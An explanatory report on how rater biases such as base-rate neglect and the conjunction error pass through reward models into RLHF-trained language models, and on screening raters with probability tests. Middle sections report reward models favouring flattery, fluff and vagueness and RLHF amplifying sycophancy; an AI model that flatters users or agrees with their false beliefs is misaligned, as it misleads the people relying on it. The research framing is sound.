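Evidence from labeling partly conflicts with base-rate neglect. A rater who ignores how rare a flaw is will raise too many false alarms, but Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) found in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* that people labeling blood cells missed more of the cancerous ones when these were rare.

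Raters who reason correctly about probability can also penalize others for doing the same. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) describe experiments from 2019 in which people were told that a man and a woman worked at a hospital, that one was a doctor and the other a nurse, and that one of them had performed surgery. Participants combined the base rates with this information almost as Bayes' rule requires. Yet they called another person unintelligent and sexist for judging the man more likely to be the doctor. Such a rater could pass any test of probabilistic reasoning and still mark down a response for using a base rate properly. Two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, showed the same inconsistency more strongly than people did, though the experiments don't show whether it came from raters or from pretraining text.

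### Long, detailed and assertive answers

Raters' preference for long and confident answers could be a common form of the conjunction error. A longer answer usually makes more claims, so preferring it looks like judging the more detailed description of Linda to be more probable. In Hosking and colleagues' data, overall quality ratings correlated with assertiveness (0.68) and complexity (0.53). *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), which collects published evidence on reward model biases, concludes that length systematically distorts human preferences.

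Researchers have drawn a similar connection for the if-then rules that some machine-learning programs produce. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) links the conjunction error to how adding conditions changes a rule's perceived plausibility. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (2018) suggests that people may prefer a rule that fits their mental image of a concept even when it is worse at telling cases apart.

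However, a preference for length does not prove a conjunction error, since a longer answer may be more useful. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites work on two methods for making a reward model less sensitive to length. Both reduced the model's overall accuracy and more than doubled its failures on prompts where raters wanted the longer response. At least part of the length preference was therefore real, and the model should have kept it.

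Reward models can also differ from people in how much they favor long answers. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rewrite answers so that they became longer, more list-like, heavier in jargon, more flattering or vaguer. It then compared which of the two versions people and four reward models chose. Averaged across the five features, having more of a feature correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. The human choices in the reward models' training data favored some of the features. For example, when only one response used jargon, people preferred it 54.4% of the time. The reward models seem to have exaggerated such tendencies.

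Reward models' preference for vague answers is also hard to explain as a conjunction error. A vague claim is more likely to be true than a specific one, but a rater who judged answers by their resemblance to a good story would tend to favor the specific one.

A team could separate the explanations by holding length and tone constant and changing only how well an added detail fits. For example, they could add a sentence to an answer about a cautious investor, saying either that she bought government bonds or that she bought a racehorse. If raters just like length, both sentences should raise the answer's ratings about equally. If they judge probability by resemblance, the bonds should make the answer seem more likely to be true than it did without the added sentence, and the racehorse should not. The team would have to ask raters how likely the whole answer is to be true, separately from which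 answer is better.

### Whether errors cancel out

Combining labels removes errors that point in different directions, but a majority vote can make a shared error worse. Suppose that each rater independently gets a comparison wrong with probability e. A majority of three is wrong when at least two of them are, which has probability

3e²(1 − e) + e³.

If each rater has a 36% chance of error, the rate among graduate students with statistical training on the Linda rating scale, the majority of three independent raters is wrong 30% of the time. At 85%, the rate among undergraduates, the majority is wrong 94% of the time. Extra votes help only while each rater is right more often than not, and Epping and colleagues found that they made results worse in the blood-cell task once individuals missed over half of the rare cells. Training on soft labels amounts to averaging the raters' stated probabilities,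 which neither enlarges nor reduces an error they share.

Psychologists disagree about whether averaging over raters would cancel out conjunction errors. *Surprisingly Rational* argues that people's judgments follow probability theory, plus random noise. If so, averaging several raters' estimates should remove much of the error. The competing theory is that people estimate a conjunction's probability by averaging the probabilities of its parts. *Surprisingly Rational* points out that this theory predicts the most conjunction errors when random variation is lowest, so averaging over raters would make the errors more consistent.

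The Linda result is too extreme for simple noise to explain. If people had the two probabilities in the right order, and noise were equally likely to push either one up or down, at most half of them would get the order wrong. For more ordinary claims, where error rates are lower, noise could explain much more of the error. A labeling team can check whether noise explains its raters' errors by averaging their estimates for each single claim and for the combination. If the average for the combination is still higher than for one of its parts, adding more raters will not solve the problem.

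Data from real preference labeling give some reason to expect shared errors. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that raters' inconsistency in two RLHF datasets was systematic and leaned in a particular direction. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. These were value judgments, and the inconsistency may have had nothing to do with probability. But the result counts against the assumption that unreliable raters only add noise.

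### From biased labels to biased answers

The best theoretical account of how rater bias spreads concerns sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with a user's false belief. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) starts from the standard goal of RLHF, which is to raise the reward while staying close to the original model. In the ideal case, training multiplies the probability of each response by e^(c·r), where r is the reward and c is how strongly training favors high rewards, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. A behavior becomes more common if the responses that show it have a higher average e^(c·r) than the others. When c is small, comparing their average rewards is enough.

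The formula is simple when a prompt has only two possible responses. If B's reward exceeds A's by Δr, then

log odds of B after training = log odds of B before training + c·Δr.

An error in the reward gap therefore becomes an error in the model's behavior, multiplied by c. In the citation example, A includes a suspicious citation and B leaves it out. If the original model writes each version half of the time and c = 1, correct labels would lead the trained model to write B 30% of the time, while the neglectful rater's labels would lead it to write B 89% of the time. With c = 2, the figures are 15% and 98.5%. Harder training strengthens the model's preference under both sets of labels, including the wrong preference it learns from the neglectful rater.

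Raters' errors matter less when the original model almost never makes the same errors. If a bad response starts with a probability of 0.1% and the labels overstate its log odds by 2.94, training with c = 1 raises that probability only to about 1.9%. Shapira and colleagues similarly argue that training has little sycophancy to amplify when the original model is confident in what it knows.

They also prove that a particular kind of rater bias determines whether the learned reward favors agreement. In their computational experiments, the reward gap predicted which way behavior moved. Length seems to work the same way, since *Reward Bias Substitution* cites work in which RLHF greatly amplified a slight lean toward longer answers in the preference data. Some evidence also comes from outside preference labeling, where Epping and colleagues found that image classifiers became more reliable when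 trained on labels corrected for a shared bias. None of this work involves conjunction errors or neglected base rates, but the mathematics does not depend on why raters favor one kind of response.

### An experiment with simulated raters

Horter and colleagues tested the later steps directly, using two sets of questions designed to provoke cognitive biases. BRU has 205 questions on eight biases, including base-rate neglect and the conjunction error. CogBias is much larger, and they used 29,000 of its questions, on 29 biases. For each question they paired a correct answer with the answer that the bias would produce. (On CogBias, "correct" means the option with the least bias according to the dataset's own measure.)

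The researchers generated the labels for these pairs rather than collecting them from people, and three times as many labels preferred the biased answer as the correct one. They used the labels to train a reward model, trained the language model Mistral-7B on its rewards, and then asked the trained Mistral-7B 2,900 new CogBias questions, ten times each. Before this training, Mistral-7B had answered 42.4% correctly.

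| Biased labels per correct label | Correct after ordinary training | Correct after weighted training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

With three biased labels for every correct one, ordinary training produced a model that gave the correct answer only 1.8% of the time. The best-fitting reward gap for such labels is 1.10, which corresponds to a 75% preference for the biased answer, so training exaggerated the majority. Raising the ratio to five to one did not lower accuracy further. This suggests that, when a developer trains on choices alone, which answer most raters choose matters more than the size of the majority. By the same reasoning, an error that raters make less than half of the time should tend to disappear in training.

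The weighted version gives each label its own weight, β, which multiplies the reward gap in the loss:

−log σ(β·Δr), with β = σ(k(θ − D)).

D is an AI judge's estimate, from 0 to 1, of the probability that the preferred answer reflects a cognitive bias. The threshold θ is the value of D at which β falls to one half, and k sets how abruptly β falls. On CogBias, the researchers used k = 30 and θ = 0.40, so a label with D = 0.2 gets a weight of 0.998 and one with D = 0.6 gets 0.002. At the lower weight, the loss barely changes with the reward gap, so the reward model learns almost nothing from the label. If the three biased labels on a question have D = 0.6 and the correct one has D = 0.2, the weighting changes the best-fitting reward gap from 1.10 in favor of the biased answer to about 5.6 in favor of the correct one.

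The judge rates the answer that the rater preferred, so a rater who resists a tempting mistake keeps full influence. On BRU, weighting by the preferred answer gave 54.6% correct, while weighting only by how tempting the question was gave 9.4%, about the same as ordinary training. Fixed weights did not help on either dataset.

On CogBias, the weighted model scored 25.2 percentage points higher than the untrained one (95% confidence interval 23.3 to 26.9), and its score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, hardly changed. The BRU result is much less certain. The weighted model scored 49.2%, far above the 9% to 10% of the ordinary versions, but its 8.3-point lead over the untrained model was not statistically significant. The BRU test set had only 21 questions, two or three for each bias, which is too few to draw conclusions about specific biases such as base-rate neglect or conjunction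 errors.

Most of the improvement seems to come from the judge. With one biased label for each correct one, the labels contain no information about which answer is right, but the weighted model still reached 82.7%. The judge itself picked out the biased answer 82.2% of the time on a separate set of CogBias questions. The gains also closely tracked the judge's accuracy on each bias. Weighting improved on ordinary training by over 80 points for the 21 biases where the judge was more than 85% accurate, and by at most one point for the four where it was less than 55% accurate. A developer with such a good judge might get equally good results by having it label the pairs.

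The experiment shows that a reward model can learn biased answers from biased labels and pass them on, even when the labels are plain choices. It cannot show how often this happens with real raters, because the researchers chose both the error rate and the questions. Every training pair contained a correct answer and a biased one, but such pairs are probably a small minority of ordinary preference data. The simulated raters also gave no confidence labels, so the experiment did not test whether reward models inherit errors in stated confidence.

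### Biases from pretraining

A reward model normally starts from a language model pretrained on text that contains human reasoning errors, so it could have a bias before it sees any labels. This is consistent with Mistral-7B's score of 42.4% before reward-model training, on two-option questions where random guessing would average 50%.

Early evidence seemed to show that models acquire these biases in training after pretraining. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) compared pretrained models with versions that had gone through instruction tuning, which trains a model on examples of instructions and good responses. The biases it measured included the certainty effect, a tendency to choose a sure prize over a risky one that is worth more on average. Scores ranged from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias and positive scores match the human pattern. OpenAI's original GPT-3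 scored 0.00, an instruction-tuned successor scored 0.24, and a later version that also had RLHF scored 0.67.

This is weak evidence that raters caused the bias. The evidence against RLHF comes from a single pair of OpenAI models, whose full training details are not public. The pretrained models may also have scored low because they did not respond to the content of the questions. In another test, GPT-3 chose the last option almost every time, whatever it was, and a model that does this cannot show a human-like bias. On logic questions, the more accurate GPT models were also more biased. The study did not test base rates or conjunctions.

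Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested whether models' biases come from pretraining or from instruction data. They trained two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two sets of instruction data, repeating each combination with three random seeds, and scored every resulting model on 32 biases. Models that shared pretraining had more similar scores than models that shared instruction data. On a measure of how distinct the groups are, which runs from −1 to 1, grouping by pretraining scored 0.104, grouping by instruction data 0.028 and random grouping 0.014. They found the same pattern in publicly available versions of Llama 2 and Mistral.

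Even 0.104 is a low score, so the groups overlapped a lot. The comparison also counts differences in the two models' design as part of pretraining. More importantly for raters, the experiment used instruction data and no reward models, and neither dataset had been chosen to teach a bias. The experiment suggests that ordinary training data leave a model's biases largely in place. This is compatible with Horter and colleagues' result, which suggests that concentrated, one-sided labels can overwhelm those biases.

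*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compares two reward models that the same developer trained on the same preference data. Given a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever in one word, the one built on Google's Gemma scored variations of "love" highest, and the one built on Meta's Llama scored variations of "freedom" highest. When the researchers trained their own reward models, more preference data narrowed this kind of difference, but overcoming most of it took roughly 100,000 preference pairs. Reward models built on a third model, Qwen, still differed from the others after that many.

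These are differences in values, and a probability error might be easier or harder to remove. Still, HelpSteer2-Preference has only 7,118 pairs after filtering, and a reward model trained on so few could keep much of what it learned in pretraining. A team that finds base-rate neglect in its reward model therefore can't assume that its raters caused it. Screening raters would not remove an error that came from pretraining, although accurate labels on the right items might help correct it.

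### The missing experiment

To settle the question, researchers would need to trace the same errors from people to a reward model and then to a language model. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) is a precedent for studying a laboratory effect in labeling work. In psychology experiments on choice blindness, researchers secretly replaced the face a participant had chosen with another, and participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. The paper adapts this method to RLHF by swapping raters' preferences.

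A study of probability errors could first test a few hundred working raters for base-rate neglect and conjunction errors. The raters would then state how likely each response in a pair is to be the better one, using pairs for which the researchers know the correct probability. Under the instructions, a response with a citation would be better than the same response without it unless the citation is fabricated. A response with extra claims would be better than the shorter version only if all of the extra claims are true. The raters would know roughly how common fabricated citations and false claims are.

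The researchers would train reward models on five versions of the soft labels, with the same pairs in each:

- labels from the raters who made the largest errors on the test
- labels from the raters who made the smallest errors
- the correct probabilities
- the correct probabilities with a known error added, such as complete neglect of the base rate
- the first set of labels, shuffled among the pairs

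The version with an added error is necessary because people who do badly on the test may also be less careful in general. If their labels and the artificially altered ones produce similar mistakes in the reward model, the probability error is probably responsible. Because the choice of pretrained model matters, the researchers should repeat the experiment with at least two pretrained models and several random seeds. With two pretrained models and five seeds, the experiment requires 50 reward models, which is affordable at the two to three billion parameters that Christian and colleagues used.

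The main result would be the error in the reward gap on new pairs, divided by the raters' error in log odds. A value of 1 would mean that the reward model inherits the error in full, and 0 that it inherits none. The pattern of errors would also help identify their cause, since errors from base-rate neglect should be larger for rarer flaws, and errors from averaging should increase with the number of claims. If reward models with the same pretraining make the same mistakes whichever labels they learn from, the raters are not the main source of those mistakes.

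Finally, the researchers would train language models on these rewards and test them on newly written questions. Famous puzzles would be a poor test, as *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) shows. Jev, an AI decision model, answered the original version of a Linda-type question correctly all 500 times. It answered an edited version incorrectly all 500 times, with an average confidence of about 95%.

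## Choosing a test of probabilistic reasoning

A team that plans to train on raters' probabilities needs to know which raters can produce good ones. Psychologists have published several short tests of this skill, mostly for research on students or for finding good forecasters. No published study appears to have compared scores on any of these tests with the quality of confidence labels on preference data, so a team has to choose a test using evidence from forecasting and laboratory psychology.

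### What the tests contain

The table gives one item for each main kind of test. The items are new but follow the pattern of published ones.

| Test | Sample item | Correct answer | Tempting answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rates | A model gets a date wrong in 10% of its answers. A checking tool flags 70% of the answers with a wrong date and 20% of the rest. It flags this answer. How likely is it that the date is wrong? | 28% | 78% |
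| Bayesian updating | One bag holds 70 red and 30 blue chips, another 30 red and 70 blue. A coin toss decides which bag you get. You draw six chips, putting each one back, and see four red and two blue. How likely is it that you have the mostly red bag? | 84% | 67% |
| Conjunction | How likely is this to be true: "The museum opened in 1974"? Many items later: "The museum opened in 1974 and its first director was an architect"? | The second answer is no higher than the first | A higher second answer |
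| Denominator neglect | One batch of 10 answers contains 1 error. Another batch of 100 contains 9. You pick one answer at random and win if it has an error. Which batch do you choose? | The batch of 10 | The batch of 100 |
| Cognitive Reflection Test | A team made 80 errors in April. The number fell by 50% in May and rose by 50% in June. How many errors did it make in June? | 60 | 80 |
| Berlin Numeracy Test | Of 200 answers, 80 are about law. An error appears in 30 of the law answers and 20 of the others. You pick one of the answers with an error. How likely is it to be about law? | 60% | 38% |
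| Coherence Forecasting Scale | A forecaster gives a strike before June a 40% chance. What is the lowest chance the forecaster can give a strike before September? | 40% | Anything lower |
| General-knowledge calibration | Which river is longer, the Loire or the Rhine? How sure are you, from 50% to 100%? | The Rhine. Over many questions, confidence should match the share of correct answers | 100% every time |

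The first two items involve Bayes' rule, but people tend to get them wrong in opposite directions. The tempting answer to the base-rate item leaves out the 10% and compares only 70% with 20%, which gives too much weight to the evidence. In the bag item, each red chip multiplies the odds of the mostly red bag by 7/3, and each blue chip divides them by 7/3. Four red and two blue chips therefore give odds of (7/3)², or about 5.4 to 1. Someone who just reports the share of red chips gives the evidence too little weight, an error that the psychologists Phillips and Edwards called conservatism in 1966. A test that only adds up the size of a person's errors would give the same score to a rater who overreacts to evidence and one who underreacts equally.

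The usual ways of scoring these problems also fit soft labels badly. Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *How generalizable is good judgment?*, used five Bayesian problems, including a well-known one in which 1% of the women screened have breast cancer, and the test is positive for 80% of women with cancer and 9.6% of women without it. After a positive test, the probability of cancer is 7.8%. The researchers recorded whether each answer was within one percentage point of the correct one and how many points off it was on average. In percentage points, answers of 1% and 15% are about equally wrong, but in log odds, 1% is off by 2.12 and 15% by only 0.74.

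Another of their tasks tests whether people know what evidence to look for. Participants had to work out which of two teams had sent an intercepted message with a particular cipher and radio frequency. They could look up two of four figures: how often each team used that cipher and how often each used that frequency. It makes sense to look up the same feature for both teams, because knowing how often the Red Team uses a cipher means little without the Blue Team's figure. Similarly, raters who learn a warning sign need to know how often it appears in good answers as well as in bad ones.

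Mellers and colleagues gave these tasks to students, ordinary forecasters and "superforecasters", who had finished in the top 2% of a large forecasting tournament. The superforecasters did at least as well as the other groups. This is encouraging, but the superforecasters were also older and better educated than the students, and those in the tournament had practiced forecasting for months.

Denominator neglect means focusing on the number of winning cases and paying too little attention to the total. In an experiment by Denes-Raj and Epstein, most people preferred 8 chances in 100 of winning to 1 in 10. *Cognitive Reflection, Decision Biases, and Response Times* pairs this problem with an easier version in which the urns hold 100 and 90 balls, so the numbers no longer make the wrong urn look better. A rater who also fails the easier version has probably misread the question or isn't trying.

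The Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) consists of questions whose most obvious answer is wrong, and researchers disagree about what it measures. *Cognitive reflection vs. calculation in decision making* contrasts two explanations of its link with decision biases: high scorers may be more inclined to check their first thought, or they may just be better with numbers. Either way, the CRT is a poor substitute for a base-rate test. According to *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving*, two studies found no association between CRT scores and performance on Bayesian problems in the usual percentage format. The review also notes that even people of high ability usually do badly on such problems.

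The Berlin Numeracy Test is a short set of word problems about proportions and probabilities. *Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters* (Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein, 2025) introduced the Coherence Forecasting Scale, which covers more of the rules that connect probabilities. One rule is that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%. Another is that allowing more time for an event cannot make it less likely. The scale also covers how the probability of "A and B" relates to those of A and B, and the rule that a bet cannot be worse than another if it is at least as likely to pay any given amount or more.

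Questionnaires about thinking style are quicker than any of these tests but much less useful. *Is experiential-intuitive cognitive style more inclined to err on conjunction fallacy* found a correlation of only 0.02 between conjunction errors and how much its 219 participants said they enjoyed thinking. People's ratings of their own skill with numbers are more useful. *Predicting biases in very highly educated samples* cites moderate to high correlations between such ratings and test scores. But those correlations may not hold for job applicants, who have a reason to exaggerate.

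### How well the tests predict forecasting accuracy

Forecasting provides the best evidence on which tests are worth the time, because forecasts can be checked against what happens. In *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests*, Merkle, Petrov and colleagues (2024) gave people tests that produced 20 scores, covering Bayesian updating, denominator neglect, the CRT, the Berlin test, the Coherence Forecasting Scale and several measures of general intelligence. Participants also forecast future values of economic, political and entertainment statistics as quantiles, such as a value they thought the outcome had a 90% chance of staying below. The researchers scored each forecast by its distance from the outcome, with larger penalties for outcomes far outside the stated range.

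In the first study, 170 people recruited on Facebook answered 15 forecasting questions, and their average test score had a correlation of 0.70 with their accuracy. In the second, 1,194 people answered 36 questions, and the correlation was about 0.67. The tests contained no forecasting questions, yet they explained a little under half of the variance in people's accuracy (the square of the correlation).

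Taking all the tests required about 103 minutes. To shorten this, Merkle and colleagues calculated how precisely each test measured the ability that the 20 scores had in common, per minute of testing. The CRT and the denominator neglect tasks did best, and took two to three minutes each. The Bayesian updating task took six minutes, and Raven's Matrices, a test of general intelligence based on visual patterns, took 11.

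In the first study, a 17-minute set of tests correlated 0.61 with accuracy (95% confidence interval roughly 0.51 to 0.70). The set consisted of the CRT, a denominator neglect task, the Berlin test, a vocabulary test and a number series task. Adding two longer intelligence tests raised the correlation to 0.67 but increased the time to 38 minutes.

Merkle and colleagues also simulated a computerized test that picks each task based on how the person has done so far. It always began with denominator neglect, which alone correlated with forecasting accuracy at more than 0.5. The order of the remaining tasks was so similar across people that the researchers suggest a fixed order would work about as well, so a labeling team can do without adaptive software.

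The denominator neglect test, which asks people to choose between chances such as 1 in 10 and 9 in 100, probably predicts forecasting accuracy partly because it reflects general ability. Scores on it correlated 0.58 with Raven's Matrices and about 0.65 with the CRT. The result does not mean that forecasters lose accuracy mainly by misjudging denominators.

Merkle and colleagues measured how much each test reveals about the ability that all the tests share. General-knowledge calibration scored very low on this measure, which shows that it has little in common with the other skills. It could still predict calibration on labeling work, and it is the test most like a confidence label. If anything, the low score is a reason to doubt that the other tests can identify raters whose confidence is well calibrated.

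Ho and colleagues ran three forecasting tournaments with rewards for accuracy, one of them on a public forecasting website. The Coherence Forecasting Scale predicted accuracy better than any other test or demographic measure they used. Merkle and colleagues ranked the scale behind the denominator neglect test, but they ranked tests by how much information each provided per minute about the ability they all measure, so both findings can be correct.

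*The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, a one-hour test from the same research project as Merkle and colleagues' work, has the strongest overall result. Its latest version explains 75% of the variance in forecasting accuracy (a correlation of 0.87). People in the top 20% of scores forecast about as accurately as superforecasters, and two thirds of known superforecasters scored above the 75th percentile. Sensitivity to base rates and Bayesian reasoning predicted accuracy even after the researchers controlled for general intelligence, which is the best reason to test probabilistic reasoning directly instead of relying on an intelligence test.

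The figure of 75% is not a measure of the reasoning items alone, however, because the test includes real forecasting questions. Past accuracy is usually the best guide to future accuracy. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, reviewed more than 40 measures of forecasting skill and put them into five groups, roughly in order of strength:

- how accurate the person's earlier forecasts were
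- how close the person's forecasts are to those of other people
- what the person does while forecasting, such as how often they update
- psychological tests
- knowledge and professional experience

For a labeling team, performance on gold items is the equivalent of earlier forecasts, and the order suggests that it should be more informative than performance on puzzles.

### From forecasting to confidence labels

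The tests are most relevant to likelihood judgments about factual claims, and to preferences where the instructions define what makes a response better, because these judgments have right answers. A preference between two poems does not. There is some evidence for the tests' relevance from outside forecasting. Winman and colleagues found that people with better numeracy gave more accurate probabilities for ordinary facts. No comparable evidence links the tests to confidence in matters of taste.

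A quantile forecaster also has to choose a range of the right width in the right place, while a rater gives one number for one claim. Errors near 0% or 100% do the most damage to a soft label, and a person could be good at quantile forecasting but still type "100" whenever they feel sure.

Raters' lack of subject knowledge also limits what the tests can predict. Merkle and colleagues chose questions that ordinary people could understand, but raters often work on medical, legal or programming answers. A rater who reasons well about probability but knows no pharmacology can still misjudge how likely a claim about drug interactions is to be true. Such a rater should give an uncertain answer, so the test may be better at predicting whether raters will admit uncertainty than whether their labels will be useful.

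Professional raters are also likely to be more alike than people recruited on Facebook, which lowers any correlation. Suppose that scores in a rater pool vary only 60% as much as in the second study. If r is the original correlation and u is the ratio of the two spreads, the correlation within the narrower group is

r·u / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

With r = 0.67 and u = 0.6, this gives 0.48, even if the test works as well for raters as for forecasters. The other differences would lower it further. Merkle and colleagues also found that most tests measured weak performers more precisely than strong ones, so a team can expect to identify raters with serious difficulties, but probably not to rank its best raters.

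### One score or several

Merkle and colleagues assume that a single number describes each person's ability. They say this is surely incorrect but useful for prediction. A total score may be enough for someone who wants accurate forecasts in general, but a labeling team has to know which error a rater makes. A rater who ignores base rates overestimates the probability of rare flaws, while one who averages the probabilities of claims is too confident in long answers.

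Liberali, Reyna and colleagues (2012), in *Individual Differences in Numeracy and Cognitive Reflection*, tested whether the same number skills predict different errors. They gave numeracy tests and the CRT to 259 Brazilian students and 190 American students. The Brazilian students also judged the probabilities of conjunctions ("A and B") and disjunctions ("A or B"), and the American students did a task on denominator neglect. The numeracy questions fell into several groups, including multiplying, reasoning about proportions, checking one's own answers and grasping which of two quantities is larger, and different groups predicted different errors. They found that the CRT is not just another numeracy test, which suggests that neither of the two explanations of it is complete.

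The Uppsala experiment fits this pattern, since selecting its participants by numeracy would have improved calibration on single facts but hardly reduced conjunction errors. The correlations between Merkle and colleagues' tests point the same way. The two denominator neglect tasks correlated at 0.82, and the easy and hard versions of Bayesian updating at 0.75. Denominator neglect correlated with updating at only 0.40 to 0.48, and the Berlin test's correlations with the other scores were all 0.38 or lower. Random error lowers all of these figures, especially for short tests, so they exaggerate how separate the skills are. Even so, a person who scores high on one test could easily do badly on another, and a single total would hide this.

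### Leaked items and answers from AI models

Well-known items lose some of their value because people remember the answers. *Investigating an alternate form of the cognitive reflection test* (Thomson and Oppenheimer, 2016) introduced a second version of the CRT partly for this reason, but that version is now widely known too. *The Behavioural Reflection Test* (Weatherhead, Salim and colleagues, 2026) estimates that having seen one of its four items raises a person's score by 0.167 points, so someone who had seen all four would gain about two thirds of a point.

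Weatherhead and colleagues report that researchers disagree about how much prior exposure to the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) matters. Large studies of repeated exposure found that the CRT still predicts what it should, but a version with changed numbers correlated more strongly with related measures than the original did. In hiring, a difference of two thirds of a point can decide whether someone passes, even if the test still ranks most people correctly. Weatherhead and colleagues also wrote four new items and gave them to 473 adults along with the older items. High scorers on the new items were more likely to say they would check a doubtful claim with an official source. Scores on the older items, adjusted for exposure, did not predict this.

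Changing the numbers in an item prevents workers from reusing a memorized answer, but a chatbot can still solve every item in the table above in seconds. The best evidence on how often online workers use chatbots comes from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026). The researchers matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users with 712,930 tasks they had submitted on Prolific, a platform that recruits paid research participants. The workers had used ChatGPT for 1.0% of the submissions, although 68% of them had used it at least once. 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions.

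These figures probably understate the risk for a screening test. About half of the assisted submissions involved knowledge or reasoning, as a screening test does. Assistance was also more common in better-paid studies, and passing a screening test can lead to weeks of paid work. Most of these workers also used other chatbots, which the researchers could not observe. Rates also vary greatly between platforms. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey on two platforms in 2025 and found signs of AI use in under 10% of responses on Prolific and over 80% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

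Even a small share of cheaters matters because nearly all of them pass, and a harder test can produce a worse group of raters by failing more of the honest applicants. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 applicants use a chatbot and all of them pass. If 40% of the other 950 pass, chatbot users make up 12% of the people hired. If the test is harder and only 10% of the others pass, chatbot users make up 34%.

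Several common countermeasures help a little:

- **Asking people not to use AI.** Prolific's *How do I prevent AI generated responses in my study* cites an experiment in which a request with a reason reduced AI use from 10.9% to 7.1%.
- **Making it harder to copy the question.** In the same line of research, disabling copy and paste and showing the text as an image nearly halved AI use. On Mechanical Turk, however, Xu and Malkin found that disabling copy and paste lowered the quality of the answers.
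- **Recording keystrokes and pasted text.** Xu and Malkin found this fairly reliable for written answers. It is much less useful for a probability, since nobody needs to paste "28".
- **Attention checks.** Prolific advises that these do not address AI use, because they were designed to catch careless people.

Automatic detection has a similar gap. Half of the assisted submissions in Sehgal and colleagues' data included choices, ratings or exact answers, while Prolific's detector checks only open-ended text. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) found that patterns across a person's whole set of answers can reveal AI use, which may help close this gap. Fully automated respondents seem to be a smaller problem. Sehgal and colleagues cite an estimate of no more than 1% on most platforms, though Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*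 notes that two authors of the study behind this estimate work for Prolific.

Penalties might work better, but workers rarely face any. Sehgal and colleagues found 60 AI-assisted submissions in studies that had explicitly banned AI and where the researchers had decided whether to pay, and those researchers paid for all 60. A registered experiment by Kuruvila, Naidu and Song (2026), *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets*, will test whether pay, penalties and technical barriers change how often people use AI.

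None of these measures makes an unsupervised test secure, so a team that will rely heavily on the result should repeat a few items, with new numbers, in a short video call. It could call everyone it is about to hire. To save time, it could instead call a random sample of them, plus anyone whose answers are exact to the percentage point.

A rater who consults a chatbot during the test may well do so at work too. *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* (Dolan, 2026) describes research in which participants tended to adopt an AI's answers without thinking critically, so they became more accurate when it was right and much less accurate when it was wrong. Confidence labels from a rater who does this would mostly reflect the chatbot's answers, which a developer could collect directly at much lower cost.

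### A 15-minute battery

The evidence favors a few separate measures, mostly in the same format as the real work. The following version suits raters who will judge how likely claims are to be true or give confidence labels for soft-label training. Nobody has tested it as a whole.

| Order | Part | Items | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Instructions and a practice item | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Single claims from model answers | 8 | 4 |
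| 3 | Choices between proportions | 8 | 2 |
| 4 | Warning signs with a stated base rate | 4 | 5 |
| 5 | A written explanation of one answer from part 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | Passages that combine the claims from part 2 | 4 | 2 |

In part 2, raters see eight factual claims, two from each of four model answers, and state how likely each is to be true. In part 6, they see four short passages, each containing the two claims from one answer, and state how likely everything in the passage is to be true. The two parts are about eight minutes apart so that raters don't see the claims and the passage side by side. Statistical training helped with the Linda problem in that side-by-side arrangement. Half of the raters should get the passages first so that the team can tell whether the order affects the answers.

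A rater's answers on the single claims limit what they can consistently say about the passage. If they give the two claims probabilities a and b, the probability that both are true can't be higher than the smaller of a and b. It also can't be lower than a + b − 1, because the chance that at least one claim is false is at most (1 − a) + (1 − b). For claims at 80% and 60%, any answer from 40% to 60% is coherent, so a rater who averages the two and answers 70% is too high. The score should be the average amount by which the four answers exceed their upper limits, because a count of violations would treat an excess of two points the same as one of 20.

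The team should choose claims whose truth it has checked, so that the same answers also give a rough first look at calibration. If a rater's true accuracy is 75%, the share of correct judgments in a set of eight will vary by about 30 percentage points in either direction, so only extreme overconfidence, such as giving 100% to several false claims, will stand out. Measuring calibration properly takes many more such claims, which the team can add during paid work.

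**Choices between proportions.** Six of the eight items follow the denominator neglect pattern, with different numbers and with the correct option sometimes in the larger batch. The other two are easy versions that catch people who aren't reading. The battery includes these items because they predicted forecasting accuracy well for the time they take. They are a general check on care with numbers, and a low score on them should not be the only reason for rejecting anyone.

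Each of the four items pairs one of two base rates with one of two warning signs. The first sign appears in 80% of flawed answers and 10% of good ones, and the second appears in 60% of flawed answers and 30% of good ones. The table shows the correct answers and the answers a rater would give if they ignored the base rate entirely.

| Base rate of the flaw | Strong sign (80% and 10%) | Weak sign (60% and 30%) |
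|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30% | 10% |
| 30% | 77% | 46% |
| Ignored | 89% | 67% |

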